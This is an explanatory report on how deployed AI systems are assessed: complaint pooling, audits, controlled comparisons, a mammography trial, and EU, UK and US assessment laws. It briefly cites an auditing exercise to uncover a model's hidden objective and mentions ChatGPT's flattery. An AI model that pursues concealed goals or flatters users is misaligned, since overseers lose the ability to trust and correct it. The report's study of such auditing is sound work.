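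NIST plans guidance on responding to incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) distinguishes attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction, and proposes separate guidance for each. The guidance on misuse and malfunction would focus on national security and public safety, so it might be of little help to an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring, evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work.

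Dai and colleagues propose collecting complaints about an AI system and analysing them statistically. People who deal with the system would report bad experiences to an administrator, which could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body. The administrator would look for patterns in the reports and act when a pattern met a condition set in advance. One refused loan application proves little, but if many financially healthy Black applicants to the same bank report refusals, a non-profit might have grounds to gather evidence for a discrimination case.

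Dai and colleagues take as their model the American reporting system for vaccine side effects, run by two federal health agencies. If reports of a condition exceed its normal frequency, the agencies investigate, as they did for heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Social media partly fill the gap, but only for failures that make a popular post. ChatGPT's flattery was funny as well as alarming and affected users of all kinds. News of an error that affects a few hundred people with an unusual illness would probably not spread in the same way.

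Pooled reports can show that a failure happens and suggest where to look, but not how often it happens. To estimate that, the administrator would have to know how many people used the system and how many of those harmed didn't report it. Some would not know about the scheme, and others would give up on a long form. A campaign could also produce a surge of reports without any change in the system. Dai and colleagues accept that their proposal would complement other evaluations and could not replace them.

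### Tests from outside and audits from inside

Researchers can test a system without waiting for a complaint by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. If the scores differ consistently, the name is the likely cause, because nothing else changed. This is good evidence of how the system responds, but not of how many real applicants it has disadvantaged or what recruiters did with the scores. Many systems also have no public interface. A benefit claimant, for example, can't run experiments on a ministry's fraud detector.

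Vadlamani and colleagues say that users, outside researchers and civil society groups normally have black-box access, which means that they can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. Third-party auditors typically have grey-box access, which means that they can also read documentation and run tests under controlled conditions. Regulators may have the same access as auditors or more. Internal teams, which tend to be the least independent assessors, have the most access. Their white-box access includes the training data and the model's inner workings.

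Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed. For a system in use, records of real decisions are at least as valuable, because an auditor can use them to find out who received false alarms and whether staff corrected them.

Even with full access, auditors can disagree about what to measure. COMPAS is a tool used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false-alarm rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant much the same risk of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

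Both statements can be true of the same data, as the disease example shows. An auditor who compares false-alarm rates among healthy patients finds no disparity, because the rate is 10% in both settings, but one who compares the share of alarms that are correct finds 67% in one setting and 14% in the other. If a condition is more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool generally can't equalise both measures, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

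### Comparison with a control group

None of these methods shows what would have happened without the system. To show that, an assessor needs similar cases that were handled another way, and a count of them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often overlook this need when they use records collected for regulators to judge how well a system performs.

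Self-driving cars are an example. California had companies report how often they disengaged the automated system during road tests, and a federal order requires reports of certain crashes. Both sets of records help regulators notice problems. But the federal data may contain several reports of one crash, and they don't include *exposure* (here, the distance driven). Suppose one company reports 30 crashes and another 10. If the first drove 6 million miles and the second 1 million, the first had 5 crashes per million miles and the second had 10. Even these rates would be misleading if the first company drove only on quiet roads.

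A study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with benchmarks for human drivers. This is stronger evidence than a crash count, provided that the benchmark matches the cars' roads and conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that comparing them reliably would take hundreds of millions of miles. The study also relied on Waymo's own records, so Lin and colleagues want transparent methods and independent replication where possible.

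Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret any data. It would state which capability they are judging, how many opportunities for failure there were, which conditions the claim covers, how events got into the records, who controls access, and what the comparison is. The argument applies equally to a ministry that cites a low number of complaints as proof that its system is fair. Lin and colleagues have not tested the contract, and they acknowledge that it may need adapting outside transport.

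A comparison can still mislead if the two groups differed from the start. If doctors use a tool mainly for difficult cases, those patients may do worse than others even though the tool helps. An assessor can adjust for recorded differences, such as age, but not for unrecorded ones.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

Random allocation deals with this problem because chance, not a doctor, determines who gets the system. The largest example here comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to screening in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram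 and helped them detect cancers. The researchers excluded 19 women from the analysis, and the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the sizes of the two groups.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the top of the interval, 1.18, is just inside that limit. The trial therefore supports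 the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. ecancer, a medical news site, nevertheless reported that AI cut later diagnoses by 12%.

The evidence on sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. Random allocation should have given both groups a similar number of cancers. Without AI, most of the extra 76 found at screening would therefore probably have been found after the study period, or never. Finding a cancer early can save a life or lead to treatment that the woman did not need, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. The prevalence problem also remains, because fewer than 1% of the women had a diagnosed cancer. Even with 98.5% specificity, about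 seven in ten positive results in the AI group were false alarms.

Swedish public funds and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the trial. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the product as version 1.7.0 of Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical. The results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, which is a long time for software. A hospital that buys a later version, or is in a country where a single radiologist reads each scan, has to judge whether the results still apply.

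### When to assess again

Rao and colleagues list the criteria for a new evaluation among the questions that the field has not settled. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) identifies data updates, retraining and the response to an incident as points at which things can go wrong. Together with the causes of failure above, this suggests that a deployer should reassess a system when:

- the developer releases a new version or retrains the model;
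- the deployer extends it to a new site, group of people or kind of decision;
- the inputs, the error rate or the share of correct alarms passes a limit set in advance;
- several people report the same harm, or one report is very serious;
- somebody has fixed a fault, since the fix can cause another;
- a fixed period has passed without any of these.

A new assessment need not start from scratch. After a small update, rerunning the old tests may be enough. But if a system that ranked job applicants is now used to choose whom to dismiss, almost all of the assessment has to be redone.

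In the earlier example of the tool for detecting disease, the hospital could decide to reassess the tool if fewer than half of its alarms turn out to be correct. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, that happens when fewer than 11% of patients have the disease. As long as somebody recorded which alarms were correct, the hospital would notice the move from the clinic to general check-ups without measuring how common the disease was. But this limit would not reveal a fall in sensitivity among older patients, so the hospital would also have to follow up some of the people the tool cleared.

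Some triggers depend on information the deployer lacks. If a vendor changes the model without telling its customers, an employer may see only that the scores look different.

### Planning the data before launch

Lin and colleagues want developers and regulators to decide before launch what later evaluations will have to measure, because an assessor can't reconstruct data that nobody collected. For a hiring tool, the employer would have to record how many people started and finished the test, each person's score and the version of the tool that produced it, the recruiter's decision, and how those hired performed. To compare groups, the employer would also need applicants' sex, ethnicity or disability, which privacy law may restrict and some applicants will prefer not to give.

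A control group needs even earlier planning, because once every office uses a system, there are no offices without it left to compare. A ministry that introduces a fraud detector in ten randomly chosen offices can compare them with the rest for six months before expanding. It can also have investigators check a small random sample of the claims the detector cleared, which is the only way to estimate how much fraud it misses. An employer could similarly interview a few randomly chosen applicants its tool ranked near the bottom.

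Some laws require monitoring after launch, but a duty to keep logs does not guarantee that the logs record who was exposed to the system or what the outcomes were. The deployer can also use the contract to require notice of every model change, records in a usable format, and permission for an outside assessor to examine them. The deployer usually has the most bargaining power before it signs.

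## What the law requires in Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law requires many organisations to assess their AI systems but seldom requires them to use an outside assessor. Its most detailed duties come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, and those duties do not apply yet. The Act defines two kinds of high-risk system. Annex III lists stand-alone uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and asylum. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party check.

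A developer whose system falls within an Annex III area may conclude that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The developer must record its reasoning, give it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. Legislators kept it, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removes the summary of the developer's reasons from the database entry.

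### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 will require some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use an Annex III system. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), names these deployers:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* associates with education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice;
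- anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

A city council that ranks job applicants with a tool like HireVue's will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a supermarket chain that uses the same tool on far more people will not. A hospital won't need one for software that reads mammograms, because that software is high-risk as a medical device and Article 27 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 27 also exempts systems for running critical infrastructure.

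The council would have to describe:

1. the part of its recruitment process in which it will use the tool;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. which groups of people the tool is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, given what the developer has disclosed;
5. how staff will oversee the tool, following the developer's instructions;
6. what the council will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

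The last item concerns harm that has already happened, so the council could satisfy it without explaining how it will prevent harm. Article 27 doesn't require the council to say whether it considered a simpler alternative, as the Canadian form does, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also doesn't require the council to consult applicants or bring in an outsider. In similar cases the council may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the developer, so the company selling the tool could supply much of the assessment.

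The duty applies to the first use. After that, the deployer must update the FRIA if it considers that one of the six items has changed. The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, but does not need the authority's approval to start using the system. Public authorities must also put a summary in the EU database. Banks and insurers do not have to do this, and police and border agencies enter their systems in a closed part of the database without the summary.

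The July amendment reduces the paperwork. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, will write a questionnaire for deployers. Deployers may also copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) into the FRIA or refer to them. This spares them from describing the same system twice, but any mistake in the reused parts carries over.

### Conformity assessment

Under Article 43, a developer must show before selling a high-risk system that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, including hiring, credit and most policing tools, the developer checks its own system without an outside body.

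Biometric systems, including face recognition, are the exception. A developer may assess one alone only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards, or specifications that the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise the system must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to test products. The standards are late, and if neither they nor the substitute specifications exist when the duty begins, every developer of a new biometric system will need an outside assessment.

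AI inside a regulated product follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. Some of these laws let manufacturers avoid assessment by a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself remove that option, provided the standards or specifications the manufacturer applies also cover the Act's requirements.

Notified bodies must be independent of the developer and its competitors, but the developer normally chooses and pays the body, which makes the check a second-party assessment as defined earlier. As an exception, the market surveillance authority does the notified body's work if the police or an immigration service will use a biometric system that needs an outside check. The July amendment adds another exception for systems under the AI Office's supervision that a company builds on its own general-purpose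 model or that form part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs an outside check, the Commission assigns the notified body and the developer pays. This resembles the British financial reviews in which the regulator picks the expert, but it will apply to few systems because most Annex III systems need no outside check.

The Commission can extend notified-body checks to the other Annex III areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough qualified bodies exist. A shortage of qualified bodies could delay an extension even if the evidence against self-assessment were strong.

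A developer must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the developer planned for in the first assessment don't count. Using it on different people, as when the hospital moved from a specialist clinic to general check-ups, may not count either if the stated purpose covers both. The EU database will include the developer's declaration of conformity, but not the test results behind it.

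### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires developers to monitor their high-risk systems once customers are using them. Developers must collect and review information from that use to find out whether they need to correct anything, and must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Authorities can read that documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

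Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26. They must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, suspend it and tell the authorities if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. An employer that keeps logs only that long, for example, could delete an applicant's scores before learning how well the people it hired did the job. Neither article requires an outside evaluator or a control group.

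The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The July amendment replaces it with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, and a voluntary template. The European Parliament and Council argue that this lets developers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. But two developers of hiring tools may then record different things, which would make it harder for a regulator to compare them.

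### The Digital Omnibus on AI and its new dates

The July amendment mainly delayed the rules. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were not ready and many governments had not yet set up enforcement authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment was adopted, found that only a limited number of countries had told the Commission which authority to contact.

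The amendment's wording leaves some doubt about when monitoring must begin. It delays only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and most duties of developers and deployers, including the FRIA. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, so the amendment does not delay them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore treats Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those delayed, so the more natural reading is that developers have nothing to monitor under Article 72 until those rules apply. The 2027 deadline for guidance on monitoring plans also fits that reading.

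The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. According to the amendment's explanatory text, a developer that lawfully sold or put into service one unit before that date can keep selling units of the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A bank using such a credit-scoring system from November 2027 would not have to carry out an FRIA for it unless the developer later redesigned it. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, but private companies have no such deadline for systems intended for their own use.

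Postponing the dates widened this exemption. Under the original timetable, an Annex III system launched in 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Now it is exempt if it launches before 2 December that year and its design does not change significantly afterwards. How many systems benefit will depend on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, so a strict interpretation would bring many of them under the Act within a year or two, while a lenient one could leave a hiring tool exempt indefinitely.

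One part of the amendment already helps with assessments by letting developers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data about ethnicity, health or religion to detect and correct bias. They may do this only where it is strictly necessary and nothing else, such as synthetic data, would work. The amendment doesn't require anyone to do so, and it bars other parties from receiving or seeing the data, which seems to rule out simply giving the data to an outside auditor.

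### Data protection impact assessments

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the assessment duty that now applies to most AI systems that affect individuals. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article gives three examples: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. A tool that ranks job applicants and leads to rejections would normally fall under the first.

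The duty rests on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which is usually the deployer. It must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. It should seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and it must review the assessment at least when the risk changes.

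An organisation must consult an outside body, the data protection authority, only if a high risk remains after the planned measures. The authority normally has eight weeks to give written advice and can prohibit the processing. The organisation rates the remaining risk itself, and if it judges that risk to be moderate, it does not have to consult the authority. The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their DPIAs. It also requires a DPIA only when a system uses personal data, so a system that allocates road repairs between neighbourhoods using only traffic counts would fall outside the duty, even if its decisions affect many people.

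The AI amendment of July 2026 left Article 35 unchanged. In November 2025 the Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR to replace national lists of processing that needs a DPIA with EU-wide lists, and to introduce a common template and method. This would make DPIAs easier to compare, but each organisation would still write its own.

### Audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act contains the EU's clearest duty to hire an outside auditor. The duty applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission. They must also assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from recommendation algorithms, at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections,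 public health and children.

An outside auditor then checks each year whether the company has met its obligations under the Act. The auditor has a right of access to the company's data and premises. It must not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, audit the company for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the opinion is not positive, the company has a month to report what it will do about the recommendations or justify rejecting them. The company must publish the risk assessment and audit within three months of receiving the audit report, but may remove confidential information.

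These conditions are stronger than those of any hiring audit described so far, but the company still selects and pays the auditor. The audits would score 2, not 3, on the scale proposed by Ghanem and Al-Bander. They also measure compliance with the Act, so they aren't an independent judgement of how an algorithm affects people.

The AI Act now builds on these audits. If an AI system is part of a very large platform, the European Parliament and Council want regulators to begin with the platform's existing risk assessment and audit. The AI Office can also investigate such systems, order access to them and appoint independent experts or auditors. An assessment by an expert whom the Office chose and paid would be fully third-party, but the law does not require the Office to appoint one.

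### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules began on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

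The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such models. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. After release, signatories should give some outside evaluators free access to the model.

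The developer appoints the evaluators, so their work is also normally second-party. It focuses on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. An evaluator could complete all of it without considering how the model treats job applicants once a vendor builds it into a hiring tool. The developer sends a detailed report to the AI Office and publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

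### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that binds states rather than companies. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty binds only signatories that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

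Each of them must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and how likely the effects are, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they should also include the views of affected people, and testing before first use and after significant changes. HUDERIA, the Council's voluntary method, is one way to do this.

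The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, states can apply the treaty's obligations or choose other measures that serve its purpose. A state could therefore comply without requiring any company to hire an outside assessor or publish an assessment.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general duty to assess the impact of AI systems. It kept the duty to carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) after leaving the EU, and public bodies in Great Britain must also consider how their decisions affect equality. The Court of Appeal enforced this equality duty in 2020, when it ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition, partly because the force had never checked, itself or through independent verification, whether the software was biased by race or sex. Its DPIA was also deficient. But the ruling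 came after the force had used the system in public, and the equality duty does not generally apply to private companies.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into these laws in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the work. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to find or prevent a fault.

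The report covers protections both before and after deployment. In discussing problems with existing protections before deployment, it examines testing by regulators. Among the remedies, it considers requiring prior approval for high-risk activities, which would go further than the EU's AI Act, under which most developers of high-risk systems approve their own. For the period after deployment, the report discusses uncertain liability, how quickly harms can multiply, and regulators' resources and technical expertise. Resources and expertise matter because a regulator without data scientists would have to take a developer's test results largely on trust.

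The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a dedicated AI Bill that bans the most dangerous uses and regulates others according to risk. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair calls for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The committee makes 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*). Duties on developers could yield evidence that an employer or council cannot get for itself.

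The government had two months to reply. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline, and the campaign group and others have since written to the prime minister. Ministers had already promised legislation on the most advanced models. But in evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the inquiry in October 2025 that the consultation was running late and that the bill would probably be too narrow to cover existing systems such as ChatGPT.

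The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies related gaps in how British law covers the most capable models. It finds that the law lacks, among other things, independent verification of developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting, and powers to gain access to a model or stop it. Neither report changes the law, so a British employer can still introduce a hiring tool with a DPIA that it wrote itself and never published.

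### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must assess | What | When | Outsider involved? | Published? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRIA (AI Act, Article 27) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | Effects on fundamental rights | Before first use; updated after changes | No; authority receives the results | Summary for most public authorities; otherwise no | No; from 2 December 2027 |
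| Conformity assessment (AI Act, Article 43) | Developer | Compliance with the Act's requirements | Before sale and after substantial modification | Only for some biometric systems and regulated products | Declaration, but not test results | Not in practice; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after sale (AI Act, Article 72) | Developer, with information from deployers | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout use | No | No | Disputed for regulated products; otherwise no |
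| DPIA (GDPR, Article 35, and UK equivalent) | Organisation that decides how to use the data, usually the deployer | Risks from processing personal data | Before processing; reviewed when the risk changes | Authority, if a high risk remains | Not required | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Systemic risks; compliance with the Act | Yearly, and before critical new features | Yes, an auditor whom the company chooses and pays | Yes, with confidential parts removed | Yes |
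| Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Severe risks from the model | Before and after release | Usually, but the developer appoints the evaluator | Summary where needed | Yes, but signing is voluntary |
| Framework Convention | States, through their own laws | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Throughout a system's life | Not required | Left to each state | Binds only states that ratify, after the first five ratifications |
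| UK general AI law | Nobody | – | – | – | – | No such law |

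## What the law requires in the United States

No federal law requires companies in general to assess their AI systems. Existing requirements come from states and cities and, for the federal government's own systems, from a White House memorandum. An employer that uses the same tool to rank applicants in New York City, Los Angeles and Denver faces three sets of rules, and only New York City requires it to use an outside auditor.

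| Rule | Who must assess | What | When | Outsider involved? | Published? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | Deployers | Risk of discrimination | Yearly and after major changes | Not required | No | Repealed before it applied |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Nobody; deployers must give notice, explanations and human review | – | – | – | – | No; from 1 January 2027 |
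| California privacy rules | Businesses that let software make significant decisions | Risks to privacy | Before a new use; by the end of 2027 for older ones | Not required | No; regulator receives counts | Yes, with later deadlines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Standards for auditors | – | – | Auditors' details, but not audits | No; main steps due by 2028 and 2029 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity | Within the year before use | Yes, usually hired by employer or vendor | Summary | Yes |
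| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Benefits, data and effects of "high-impact" AI | Before use, then periodically | No, a reviewer inside the agency | Summaries of waivers | Issued April 2025; compliance due April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Largest developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risks | Before release and during internal use | Not required, but developer must disclose any role | Summary | Yes |
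| New York RAISE Act | Largest developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risks | Similar to California | Not required | Summary | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risks; compliance with the law | As above, plus a yearly audit | Yes, from 2028, hired by the developer | Summary, plus some audit results | No; from 1 January 2027 |

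### Colorado's repealed assessments

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad AI law. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. A deployer would have had to assess each system every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment would have described the system's purpose and data, the risk of discrimination and the plans for monitoring. The deployer could have written it alone and would have had to show it only to the state's attorney general, on request, so the law would mostly have produced self-assessments that the public couldn't read.

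The law never took effect. Companies complained that it was unworkable, legislators postponed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the new law removes the impact assessments, the risk management programmes, the duty of care to avoid discrimination and the reports to the attorney general.

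From 1 January 2027, deployers will instead have duties towards individuals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that these duties apply when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, for example by ranking people. An employer using such a ranking must tell applicants in advance, although a prominent public notice is enough. An employer that rejects someone has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to overrule the tool, and must not simply defer to it.

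Developers must also give deployers documentation of the tool's known limitations and harmful uses, and tell them about material updates. Notice of updates would help an employer whose vendor changes the model.

These rights can expose an error in one person's case, such as a wrong employment date. They are much less likely to expose a pattern across applicants, and the new law doesn't require anyone to compile the records that would show one.

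The law also has wide exemptions. Most health-care organisations are exempt from its main duties, insurers that follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms generally count as compliant, and fraud prevention does not count as a "consequential decision". Only the attorney general can enforce the law. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, companies normally get 60 days to fix it before enforcement.

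Colorado's privacy law still requires a company to write a data protection assessment before processing personal data in ways that present a heightened risk of harm, which can include profiling. The state's rules, reproduced in ANA's *Data Risk Assessments* (2024), call for a "genuine, thoughtful analysis" of the risks. But the privacy law does not protect people as employees or job applicants, so the repeal leaves a gap for hiring tools in particular. Virginia, Connecticut and several other states require similar assessments.

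xAI's lawsuit could still delay the replacement. The company argued that the 2024 Act violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the federal government moved to intervene on its side, which it had not done before in a suit against a state AI law. Colorado's attorney general then agreed to suspend enforcement, and the court made the agreement binding. It covers both the old Act and its replacement, and protects companies for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. When Polis signed the new law, xAI had signalled that it would file a new request, due by 11 June 2026. If such a request is still undecided on 1 January, companies will have duties under the new law that the attorney general can't enforce. The repeal removed many of the provisions xAI objected to, though, and EPIC notes that this may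 make some or all of its claims moot.

### California's privacy risk assessments

California took the opposite course and introduced an assessment duty. The state privacy agency's rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a risk assessment when a business uses automated technology to make a "significant decision" about someone's employment, education, housing, lending or health care. Insurance is not on the list. The act applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so a city council or a public hospital does not have to comply.

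Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, explain that the regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside this definition if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, but the agency removed that wording after critics said the rules reached too far.

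An employer that automatically rejects the bottom third of a ranking would therefore have to assess the tool, but one whose recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one consideration would not, unless something else triggered an assessment, such as processing sensitive data. The employer decides which description fits. California's employment discrimination rules cover tools that only support a human decision, but they don't require an assessment.

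In the assessment, the business identifies the benefits of the processing, its possible negative effects and the safeguards. It also names the people who supplied information and those who approved the assessment. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) notes that at least one approver must have a say in whether the processing goes ahead. Under the privacy act, the purpose of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, but the business itself weighs those risks and benefits.

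The California Privacy Protection Agency cut several requirements before it finished its rules. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, a draft would have made businesses explain how each safeguard addressed the harms they had identified, and record certain evaluations of their automated tools. The agency deleted both requirements to simplify compliance. Policies to ensure that a tool works and doesn't discriminate unlawfully are now an example of a safeguard that a business "may consider". An employer could complete its assessment of a hiring tool without calculating an impact ratio.

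The deadlines are staggered:

| Date | What a business must do |
|---|---|
| Since 1 January 2026 | Assess a new high-risk use before it begins |
| 1 January 2027 | Start giving people notice, access to information and ways to opt out of automated decisions |
| 31 December 2027 | Finish assessing uses that began before 2026 |
| 1 April 2028 | File information about the assessments from 2026 and 2027; then file every year |

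A tool launched in December 2025 can therefore run for two years before anyone has to assess it. The business must review its assessment every three years, and must update it within 45 days of a material change. It must keep the assessment until the processing ends or until five years after completing the assessment, whichever is later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

Businesses send the agency the number of assessments, the types of processing and personal data they covered, and an executive's declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true. They do not file the assessments themselves, as Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) points out. An earlier draft would have required an executive to certify that they had reviewed, understood and approved every assessment, but the agency also dropped this requirement. The agency or the attorney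 general can demand a full report, which the business must provide within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of the filings. This should show the public how many assessments businesses made, but probably not whether any of them led a business to change or abandon a system.

### Audit bodies without a duty to be audited

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further California laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer or deployer to have an audit, although Fox-Sowell (2026) calls them "new audit requirements" in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

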